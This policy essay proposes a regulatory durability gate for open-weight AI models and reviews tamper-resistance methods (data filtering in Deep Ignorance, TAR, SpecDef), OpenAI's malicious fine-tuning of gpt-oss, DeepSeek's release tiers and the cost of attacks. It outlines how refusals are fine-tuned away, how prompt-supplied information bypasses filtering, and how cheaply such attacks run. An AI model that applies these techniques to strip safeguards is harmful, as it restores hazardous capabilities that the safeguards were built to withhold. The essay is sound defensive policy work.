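Every safeguard described so far starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material or could easily learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the material from the training text. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

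Examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computing, so the team filtered them in two stages. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats, then ran a text search for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data, which cleared about 92 per cent of the pre-training text. In the second stage, a small language model classified each remaining document by whether it was about the unwanted subject or merely used some of the same words. The procedure used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

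The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and threw out everything the word search flagged. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents. Much of that was probably harmless, because in a later phase of training, where the team ran both versions, the small model cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text as a baseline and others on filtered versions.

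To measure what the models knew, the team started with the biology part of the question set that Tamirisa and colleagues had used. They found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so a model could appear to know biology when it didn't. They dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that test.

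The fine-tuning attack trained the models on the same 24,453 documents that the team had used to build the word list, exactly the kind of text that the filter had withheld. It made two passes through the documents, totaling about 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps. The team ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank adapters. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted substantially throughout, with more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards.

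The step counts exaggerate the gap between the TAR and *Deep Ignorance* tests. TAR used 64 examples per step and *Deep Ignorance* used 16, so TAR's 500 steps cover 32,000 examples and *Deep Ignorance*'s 10,000 steps cover 160,000. *Deep Ignorance* therefore used five times as many examples over twenty times as many steps. However, its examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long, far longer than many of those in the TAR tests.

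O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning by training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a user with no bad intentions might. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it handles dangerous material.

Filtering also seems to harm a model's other abilities much less than TAR does. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall decline in abilities unrelated to biology on tests of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. However, the evidence comes from modest models that had no training as assistants, and the team stopped once the baseline passed 50 per cent on the standard biology questions. They leave open how filtering would perform in larger and more capable models.

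They also acknowledge that the durability figure, 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, is not very large in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main obstacle, since collecting accurate material on a dangerous subject takes expertise and money.

Developers have to filter the data before pre-training. This matters for a release rule because a developer who discovers that a finished model is dangerous cannot add the protection without training the model again. TAR, despite its faults, can be applied to a finished model.

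The team hoped that teaching the models falsehoods would work better than only filtering out dangerous documents. They had another language model rewrite those documents with errors and mixed the results into the training text. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology helped the models guess the multiple-choice answers.

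### When the information is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was included.

This is a serious gap because many people now use language models as agents that search the web and read what they find. OpenAI accounted for this by giving gpt-oss a web browser in its worst-case biology tests. A gate that tested only what a model could recall would make a filtered model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

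With circuit breaking added, models resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information, and testers applying a durability gate are certain to fine-tune the model.

How much the gap matters depends on how easy the information is to find and understand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a passage with a search tool could simply read it, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in a clear abstract, but it is less reassuring when a novice has twenty technical papers and may need the model to work out which parts matter and how they fit together.

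### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking does

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology. They say the approach can be applied to other domains, but their explanation of why it works gives some reason to doubt that it would work for cyberattacks.

Filtering worked well for hazardous biology, but when other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differed because knowledge is easier to filter out than propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A propensity, such as a willingness to insult people or go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

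Some hacking knowledge is precise, such as the details of a flaw in a particular program, and a filter could remove it. But much of the skill consists of reading code, working out what it does when something unexpected happens, and writing more code to exploit any mistakes. Programmers do nearly the same thing when they look for bugs. A filter strict enough to remove the skill would have to remove a large amount of ordinary programming material, leaving the developer with a model that few programmers would want.

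Attackers probably also have an easier job in cybersecurity than in biology. If a lack of good data is what limits them, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, it limits them more in biology, where checking whether a procedure works can take a laboratory and weeks of effort. A computer can check almost at once whether an attempt to break into a practice system has succeeded. OpenAI used hacking contests of this kind to train its worst-case version of gpt-oss. An attacker could use similar exercises to build up a model's skills without first collecting expert documents.

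The contrast between biology and hacking rests more on argument than on experiment, although I think the argument is strong. TAR's cybersecurity version might seem to contradict the argument, because it held at 28.6 per cent after attack and lost only 7.5 points in other subjects, the smallest loss of the three. But the test asked multiple-choice questions about security, and the measure of useful ability left out subjects related to the one being blocked. Neither figure shows whether the model could still write good software or break into a computer.

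For a release rule, this means that a developer might pass a biology test by filtering and have nothing comparable to offer on cyberattacks.

### Newer approaches

Work since *Deep Ignorance* has returned to protecting finished models. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses TAR's basic strategy with larger simulated attacks. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method, SpecDef, which tries to make all fine-tuning slow. Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill towards lower error, and where the ground curves sharply, the walker has to take short steps to avoid overshooting. SpecDef sharpens the curves by enlarging some of the numbers inside selected layers of the network, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. If L is the sharpest curvature,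 the safe step size is about 1/L, and even under ideal conditions the number of steps needed grows with the square root of L. Making L a hundred times larger therefore multiplies the steps by about ten. The developer chooses the multiplier and can therefore adjust the claimed budget of steps. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about methods like SpecDef can restore fast fine-tuning with only a proportional increase in model size. They present the slowdown as useful against accidental misuse and treat motivated attackers as a separate, harder problem. SpecDef also slows every kind of fine-tuning, including the hospital's. A gate that counted fine-tuning steps and allowed only standard training methods might pass a SpecDef model by a huge margin, even though an informed attacker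 could undo the protection.

The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so refining these methods won't solve the problem. The objection applies less to filtering, because faster training does not supply the missing knowledge.

The table lists what each method's developers claim. The budgets are not directly comparable because the models, attacks and tests all differ.

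| Method | Type of safeguard | Durability claimed | Cost in useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models (Henderson and colleagues) | Blocks learning of one chosen task | Almost no head start over random weights, after a search of 50 fine-tuning attempts on a tiny model | None found on the one task the developer wanted to keep |
| TAR for knowledge (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Unlearning, hardened against simulated attacks | 500 steps; average scores after attack of 27.1 to 35.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25 | 10.6 points on average in unrelated subjects |
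| TAR for refusals (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Trained refusal, hardened in the same way | Ten passes through 541 harmful examples; 63.9 per cent of harmful requests then succeed, against 72.5 without TAR | Conversation score falls from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 |
| *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) | Filtering of training data | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens; fails if the attacker also supplies the information in the prompt | No overall loss found outside biology |
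| SpecDef (Rosati and colleagues) | Slows all fine-tuning | Adjustable slowdown, which an informed attacker can undo | Answers stay the same, but harmless fine-tuning slows too |

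## Deciding which models must pass

Durable safeguards have drawbacks, and requiring them for every open-weight model would impose those drawbacks on many models that could not help anyone do serious harm. It makes more sense to limit the rule to models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Rule-writers can identify these models in four main ways: by the computing power used in training, by an absolute level of dangerous ability, by comparison with existing open-weight models, or by comparison with the most capable models in the world.

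### Four possible triggers

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act and the American bills use compute thresholds. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call compute a coarse measure because its relation to ability changes as training methods become more efficient. They would place a model in a stricter tier if its compute was high, but would not exempt it just because its compute was low.

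A developer can also use less compute by training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that Anthropic and US officials have accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using American models in this way to train Kimi K3. If small models can acquire dangerous abilities this way, a compute threshold will miss them. It will also catch some large models that pose little danger, such as one whose developer removed hazardous biology from its training text.

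An absolute capability threshold is tied directly to the harm. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. A regulator who borrowed this definition would have to specify which other tools novices are assumed to have. If those include last year's open-weight models, each release reduces the help that the next one adds, and the threshold is no longer absolute.

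Measuring how much a model would help a novice build a weapon is a bigger problem. Nobody can ask novices to build one and see who succeeds, so testers mostly use harmless substitutes, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model could do well on these tasks and still be of little use to a novice, or do badly and still help with a step nobody thought to test. An absolute threshold also misses any danger that its drafters left out.

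The argument for comparing a model with existing open-weight models is that withholding it protects hardly anyone if people can already freely download an equally capable one. The comparison also spares the regulator from deciding how much danger is too much. But the existing models may already be too dangerous, and the trigger would then exempt a new model that is just as dangerous.

Comparing models with the world frontier identifies the newest abilities, which defenders have had the least time to prepare for. It misses models that are somewhat behind the frontier but still dangerous, and these will become more common as the frontier moves further past the danger level. It can also flag models that are fairly safe. In 2025, OpenAI's most capable released models were well below its "High" level in cybersecurity, so a model could have matched them without being especially dangerous in that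 area.

For a durability gate, the absolute threshold is the best of the four. The gate exists to prevent particular harms, and the other measures can stop tracking those harms. Compute could still serve as an easy first screen, as long as the regulator can also require testing for a smaller model that looks dangerous.

### The stripped-model test as the entry check

An absolute threshold is useful only if the tester measures the model after modifying it as an attacker would. OpenAI's researchers criticised other developers for reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests, since a determined attacker will modify that version. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's own released model, gpt-oss, scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline.

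The entry check should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed and with the tools an attacker would have. If the model's best result is below the threshold, the developer can publish the weights without proving that any safeguard withstands tampering. Otherwise, the developer has to provide that proof first.

For a method like TAR, the developer can test a copy of the model saved before the safeguard was added, which avoids having to remove a safeguard designed to be hard to remove. A model trained on filtered data has no such copy, so the tester must teach it the missing subject. The rule has to limit that teaching just as it limits the attacker in the gate.

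A low score exempts the developer from the gate, so the developer has a strong reason to test gently. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence of effort as well as the score: what the tester tried, how much computing it used, and whether the results were still improving when it stopped.

### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could do a great deal of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and the company's most effective training methods.

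The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it on a mixture of public and in-house data with access to a web browser, because earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

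OpenAI compared the biology results with those of a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On another set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High" but was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss may not have been very far from the threshold.

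OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though often by little or nothing. Its clearest lead was on questions about laboratory procedures that biologists had used but that were not available online. This lead deserves more weight than the near-ties because a model can't answer those questions by looking them up. But OpenAI did not give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

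In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

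OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might do better with more varied data, more elaborate tools, or further pre-training on the material OpenAI had filtered out.

The reassuring result in cybersecurity applies only to models of that generation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that in April 2026, eight months after the gpt-oss study, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. A regulator therefore could not use an older model's pass to exempt a new one.

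### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab described a three-part assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small. One part was its worst-case fine-tuning study. In the second, the company ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models scored in line with other open-weight models. For the third, it gave four outside organisations early access. One, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage.

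The company considered it important that a model not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities, but did not consider this sufficient. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is better than comparing test scores alone, because an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that is easier to run. But even if a comparison with existing open-weight models shows that Inkling adds little to the danger, the danger may still be unacceptable.

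### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy that uses both kinds of comparison. According to TechNode, the company classifies each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model could therefore be at the top level for cyberattacks and the bottom level for biology. The conditions in the table come from two press accounts, 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

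| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines; strict measures to reduce risk, preferably ones that still work after release; testing without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
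| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, documented internally; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The framework defines red lines by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and what the model enables that source to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

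This rule can block a release, and at L3 the default is not to publish. The decision depends on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the company has allowed for safeguards and circumstances. The reported conditions do not include a hostile fine-tuning test or an attack budget that safeguards must withstand. The closest condition is a preference at L2 for measures that still work after release. The company could approve an L3 model whose refusals are easy to remove if it concluded that likely attackers would still lack the materials or skills to cause a disaster.

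DeepSeek's policy also considers whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is useful for a model on the company's own servers but much less useful for open weights, because users can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model and promised not to alter or veto the findings. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. But Concordia warned that the improvements depended on safeguards that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could bypass. Anyone analysing residual risk carefully would therefore give those safeguards little weight.

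Outsiders may find it hard to check whether DeepSeek does this. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, and inviting outside experts is optional. The company promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons for each release. But 观察者网 reports that the policy had been removed from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, the day after it appeared. The policy may still be in force, but the promise is harder to enforce now that the public can't read the official text.

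A regulator could turn DeepSeek's approach into a durability gate by letting the developer count a safeguard towards the safety margin only if it had survived the stated attack budget.

### One model, three outcomes

Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 60 points on an agreed test of dangerous biology, and a developer wants to release the weights of a hypothetical model called Larch.

In the first case, the tester strips Larch's safeguards, trains it as hard as the rule allows, and gets it to 45 points. That is below the threshold, so the developer may publish Larch with ordinary refusals. Somebody will probably remove them within a day, but the tester has already shown that Larch without them is not dangerous enough to need tamper-resistant safeguards.

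In the second case, the stripped version scores 72, so Larch has to go through the gate. The developer adds a safeguard, and a tester attacks it using the full attack budget. The best attack reaches 50 points and Larch remains useful for ordinary work, so the developer may publish the weights. Someone with far more resources could still reach 72 points, so the public's safety depends on whether the rule-writer chose a sensible budget.

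In the third case, the stripped version again scores 72, but an attack within the budget brings the protected model back up to 70. The developer is not allowed to publish the weights. It could keep them private and offer monitored access, or remove more of the dangerous knowledge and start again at the entry check.

Publication depends on durable safeguards only in the second case, and some proposals would rule it out even with them. Toh and Jain, for example, would give a model wider access within its tier if its safeguards survived hostile fine-tuning, but would never make a top-tier model's weights public.

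DeepSeek's policy could lead to a different answer in the third case. If the strongest open-weight model scored 65 and the frontier stood at 80, Larch would be at L2 for biology. If the red-line analysis were favourable and the committee approved, the company could publish Larch even though an attacker could restore its score to 70.

### When a released model becomes more dangerous

The entry check measures what a tester can get out of a model with the methods and tools available at the time. After release, others can fine-tune the model again, merge it with other models or connect it to new software. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original therefore does not apply to modified copies, which nobody has to evaluate before use.

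A good stripped-model test deals with part of this objection, because the tester has already removed the refusals and tried further training. But the test can't cover methods nobody has invented yet. If Larch scored 58 against a threshold of 60, a modest improvement in tools could raise its score above 60 a few months later, when the developer could no longer recall it.

The obvious remedy is to set the pass mark below the level the regulator considers dangerous. OpenAI's study roughly indicates how large the gap should be. A five-point gap would have covered the gains from the additional methods the researchers tried in cybersecurity, but it would have been far too small in biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Testers should therefore apply every known method during the test and reserve the gap for later refinements.

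Toh and Jain would move a model towards the strictest tier if it can work for long periods with little supervision or acquire resources for itself, even if its other abilities would not put it there. With open weights, the user decides how much freedom the model gets, so the tester should also assume that an attacker will use the most capable agent software they could obtain.

Regulators could also retest published models as tools improve, to measure how quickly the models' dangerous abilities grow after release. If the gap proved too small, they could widen it for later models.

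### When other releases move the line

Relative triggers have a different weakness, which is that a model's status can change even when the model doesn't. Under DeepSeek's scheme, Larch, which scores 72, is at L2 while the strongest open-weight model scores 65. If another company then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, Larch drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. A closed model can also lower Larch's level. If the frontier were at 70, Larch would be at L3, and a new closed model that scored 80 would move it to L2.

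Kimi K3 shows how far a single release might move the line. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, and according to The Indian Express, it reportedly performs on a par with leading American models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That claim is about general performance, whereas DeepSeek compares models by risk area. But if an open-weight model did match the frontier in one of those areas, no model could be at L2 there. Weaker models would be at L1 and all others at L3, so a difference of one point could decide whether a model faced DeepSeek's lightest conditions or its strictest.

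Like Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI warned that small increases in risk could add up, and recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates will record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to each danger. This should help, but a model at L1 needs no red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could record a growing total without comparing it with any fixed limit.

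A regulator who wanted to keep the comparison could fix its baseline, for instance by counting only the open-weight models available on the day the rule took effect. Developers could still argue that their models added nothing to what was public then, but they could not rely on anything their competitors had published since. However, a developer might have to withhold a model when a more dangerous one was already circulating, which would protect very few people. If the regulator made an exception every time this happened, one developer beyond its reach could undo the rule for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

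## Setting the attacker's budget in steps, data or dollars

If a stripped model scores above the danger threshold, its developer must show that the safeguards last, and the rule must specify how hard a tester has to try to break them. Researchers usually report this effort as a number of training steps. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, tested its models with longer fine-tuning attacks than any earlier study it reviewed. The computing for each attack cost well under $200 at 2026 prices, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious crime.

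### The gate as a formula

In mathematical form, a model M passes the gate if:

max H(a(M)) ≤ T, over every attack a with cost(a) ≤ B

and V(M) ≥ U

- M is the model as the developer proposes to release it, with its safeguards in place.
- a is an attack, and a(M) is the model that comes out of it.
- B is the attack budget, and cost(a) is the cost of the attack in the same unit.
- H is the harmful score, such as the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly, and T is the highest score the rule allows.
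- V is the score for ordinary useful work, and U is the lowest score the rule allows.

The hypothetical model Larch, with T set at 60, passed when the best attack reached 50 and failed when it reached 70. Because the formula takes the maximum, one successful attack is enough to fail a model, even if all the others are unsuccessful. A larger budget adds attacks without removing any, so raising B can only make the gate harder to pass.

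An attack can succeed or fail by chance, so a rule has to state how many times the tester repeats each attack as well as the maximum. Whether TAR held at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who runs it three times has an 86 per cent chance of never seeing it work, but if 100 people try it independently after release, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed.

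The formula also has no condition on how useful the model remains after an attack. *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models seemed harmful because they complied with dangerous requests, although the attack may have left them too damaged to give real help. Raising the permitted loss to 20 per cent increased the harmfulness scores, so the choice of threshold could decide whether a model passes. The condition matters most for tests of refusal, because a badly damaged model would score only about 25 per cent, by guessing, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

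### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) set out an early formal version of such a test two years before SpecDef. It called a model "immunized" if it met four conditions: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Strong resistance keeps the harmful score from rising above a limit, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance does so only for a certain number of training steps, which the defender tries to make too expensive for the attacker. A durability gate requires only weak resistance, and newer methods aim for the same standard. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, describes its safeguard as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and reports a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance. Whether such a safeguard passes depends on where the rule-writer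 sets the attacker's budget, B.

Stability means the protected model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks, which U represents in the formula. Generalization means the safeguard holds against data the developer did not use to build it. The minimum test is an attack with different examples of the same harm, and a harder test uses a different kind of harm. If the test is a gate, the tester must therefore keep its attack data secret from the developer.

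Trainability means users can still teach the model harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. Rosati and colleagues made this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is also protected against attackers. But they warned that people with harmless purposes would then have a reason to undo the defence. The formula has no term for trainability, and a rule-writer who cares about the benefits of open weights should add one. The rule could, for example, require the protected model to learn an agreed harmless task in at most 1.5 times the usual number of steps.

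The paper also considers two ways to set the harm limit. The stricter limit is how harmful the ordinary safety-trained model is before any attack. The looser one only requires the protected model to be less harmful than an unprotected model after the same attack, which Rosati and colleagues didn't think should count as a real defence. TAR's refusal version would meet the looser limit, because after attack it complied with harmful requests somewhat less often than the ordinary model did after the same attacks. But it would miss the stricter limit, because it complied far more often than the ordinary model did before any attack.

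### Comparing the units

Steps are the easiest unit to manipulate. A tester could halve the batch size and still report 10,000 steps after showing the model half as much text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also affects the result. At a very low rate, the model hardly changes in 10,000 steps, and at a very high rate, the training ruins it. The safeguard would seem to have held in both cases, so *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing the full range between these extremes. O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate for their hostile fine-tuning, and a different rate might have made the attack more effective.

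Some tampering involves no training steps, such as editing the weights directly. O'Brien and colleagues also tried disturbing the model's internal signals while it ran, using only 64 rounds of adjustment. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, though not on their harder test. An attack that needs no training steps fits within any step budget, so the formula includes it, but a tester who took "10,000 steps" to mean 10,000 steps of fine-tuning might never try it.

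A token budget accounts for batch size but treats all text as equally useful to an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed Wikipedia text into their attack data, the attacks did not improve, so a tester could use up the budget on text that doesn't help. A token budget also counts repeated text each time it is used. Their 305 million tokens came from two passes through the same documents, so an attacker would have to collect only half that many. The budget also goes out of date as better attack data becomes available, for instance when newer models can write it.

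A budget set in computing operations accounts for both the number of tokens and the size of the model, and it doesn't depend on chip prices. But the same budget achieves more as methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers language models in general, and hostile fine-tuning may improve faster or slower. A tester could also waste the budget on one long run with poor settings, when a real attacker would try many short ones.

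Dollars are easier for legislators to understand, and a dollar budget can cover people and data as well as chips. But the price of computing is unstable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term prices rose faster, from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A fixed dollar budget would have bought 18 per cent less computing at the end of that month than at the start, so a developer could make the test easier to pass by running it when prices are high.

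Rental prices rose even for older chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the price of renting an H100 had risen 35 per cent since January, and the price of renting the newer H200 had risen 160 per cent. A rule that assumed prices fall steadily every year would have been wrong in 2026, though better algorithms may still make attacks cheaper in the long run.

Elapsed time depends mostly on how many chips the attacker rents, since eight chips can do in about an hour what takes one chip nearly nine hours. An attacker who has downloaded a copy of the weights also has no deadline. Time is a better unit for people's work, because more hardware can't easily replace a month of a good engineer's attention.

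Expertise may matter most and is the hardest to write into a rule. Two testers with identical computers can get very different results if only one has broken a similar safeguard before. Smartcard certifiers deal with this by scoring time, skill and equipment together. A skill limit also goes out of date quickly, because once an expert publishes working code, a beginner can run it, and AI models can increasingly help with the rest.

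The rule should probably state the main budget in operations, which an inspector can check against the tester's computer logs, and add a separate allowance for skilled work and data. It should also require testers to try a range of learning rates and a set of attacks that need no training. The regulator could start from a dollar figure, since people can argue sensibly about dollars, and publish the price it used to convert dollars into operations.

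### What the longest attacks cost

At six operations per weight for each token, a *Deep Ignorance* attack, rounded to 300 million tokens, takes:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job, so the attack would take one chip about 8.6 hours. The same attack on a model with 49 billion active weights would take about 61 hours. Active weights are the ones used to process a given token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and different tokens can use different ones.

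EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and at a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. The cloud company Nebius raised its own price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table shows the cost of a single attack and of a search over 100 runs with different settings.

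| Attack | H100 hours | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights, one run | 8.6 | $24 | $30 | $39 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 100 runs | 860 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $3,900 |
| 49 billion active weights, one run | 61 | $168 | $216 | $276 |
| 49 billion active weights, 100 runs | 6,100 | $16,800 | $21,600 | $27,600 |

The figures for the larger model are probably too low. An attacker has to keep all its weights in memory, including the idle ones, and this could take many chips, which would run less efficiently together.

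The estimate for the smaller model can be checked against a measurement. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. If that covers all four attacks, each took 8.5 chip-hours, almost exactly as estimated. If each attack took that long, the estimate is about four times too low. 정 gives a September price of $4.56 an hour for an H200, so the four attacks together cost $155 in the first case or $620 in the second.

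The TAR tests were even cheaper. One 500-step attack on that eight-billion-weight model would have cost about $6 at $2.74 an hour, even if each of the 32,000 examples had been 2,048 tokens long.

The formula leaves open whether B limits each attack or the tester's whole effort. *TamperBench* tries 40 combinations of settings for each of nine attacks, or 360 runs per model. At full *Deep Ignorance* length on the larger model, those runs would cost about $60,000. But once somebody publishes the settings that worked, the next attacker needs only one run, which costs $168. B should therefore limit the cost of repeating the successful attack, and the tester should have a separate, much larger budget for finding it.

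### Data and skilled work

These sums leave out two expenses that could easily exceed the cost of computing. The first is collecting the data. The attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 24,453 scientific documents that other researchers had already collected. If an expert spent five minutes checking each document, the work would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $100,000, more than 4,000 times the computing cost of one run.

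An attacker might get by with much less, since a language model could do most of the sorting and a smaller collection might work nearly as well. But if good data is the main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, then a test that gives the attacker a ready-made collection assumes a better-resourced opponent than its computing budget suggests. The rule should specify whether the tester gets the data for free. It is safer to assume the tester does, because a collection can leak or circulate like any other file, and later attackers can then use it for free.

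The expense of skilled work also falls mainly on whoever attacks first. Three months of an engineer's time at $10,000 a month would cost $30,000, more than any computing bill in the table.

For refusals, both expenses nearly disappear, since the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything and can use free software.

### RAND's attacker classes

Rule-writers can borrow a scale of attackers from computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. The last two columns of the table convert each budget into H100 time at $2.74 an hour, assuming the attacker spends it all on chips.

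| Class | People and time | Budget | Operations it could buy | Runs against the 49-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 6 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 60 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 5 × 10²³ | 6,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied experience, one year | $10 million | 5 × 10²⁴ | 60,000 |
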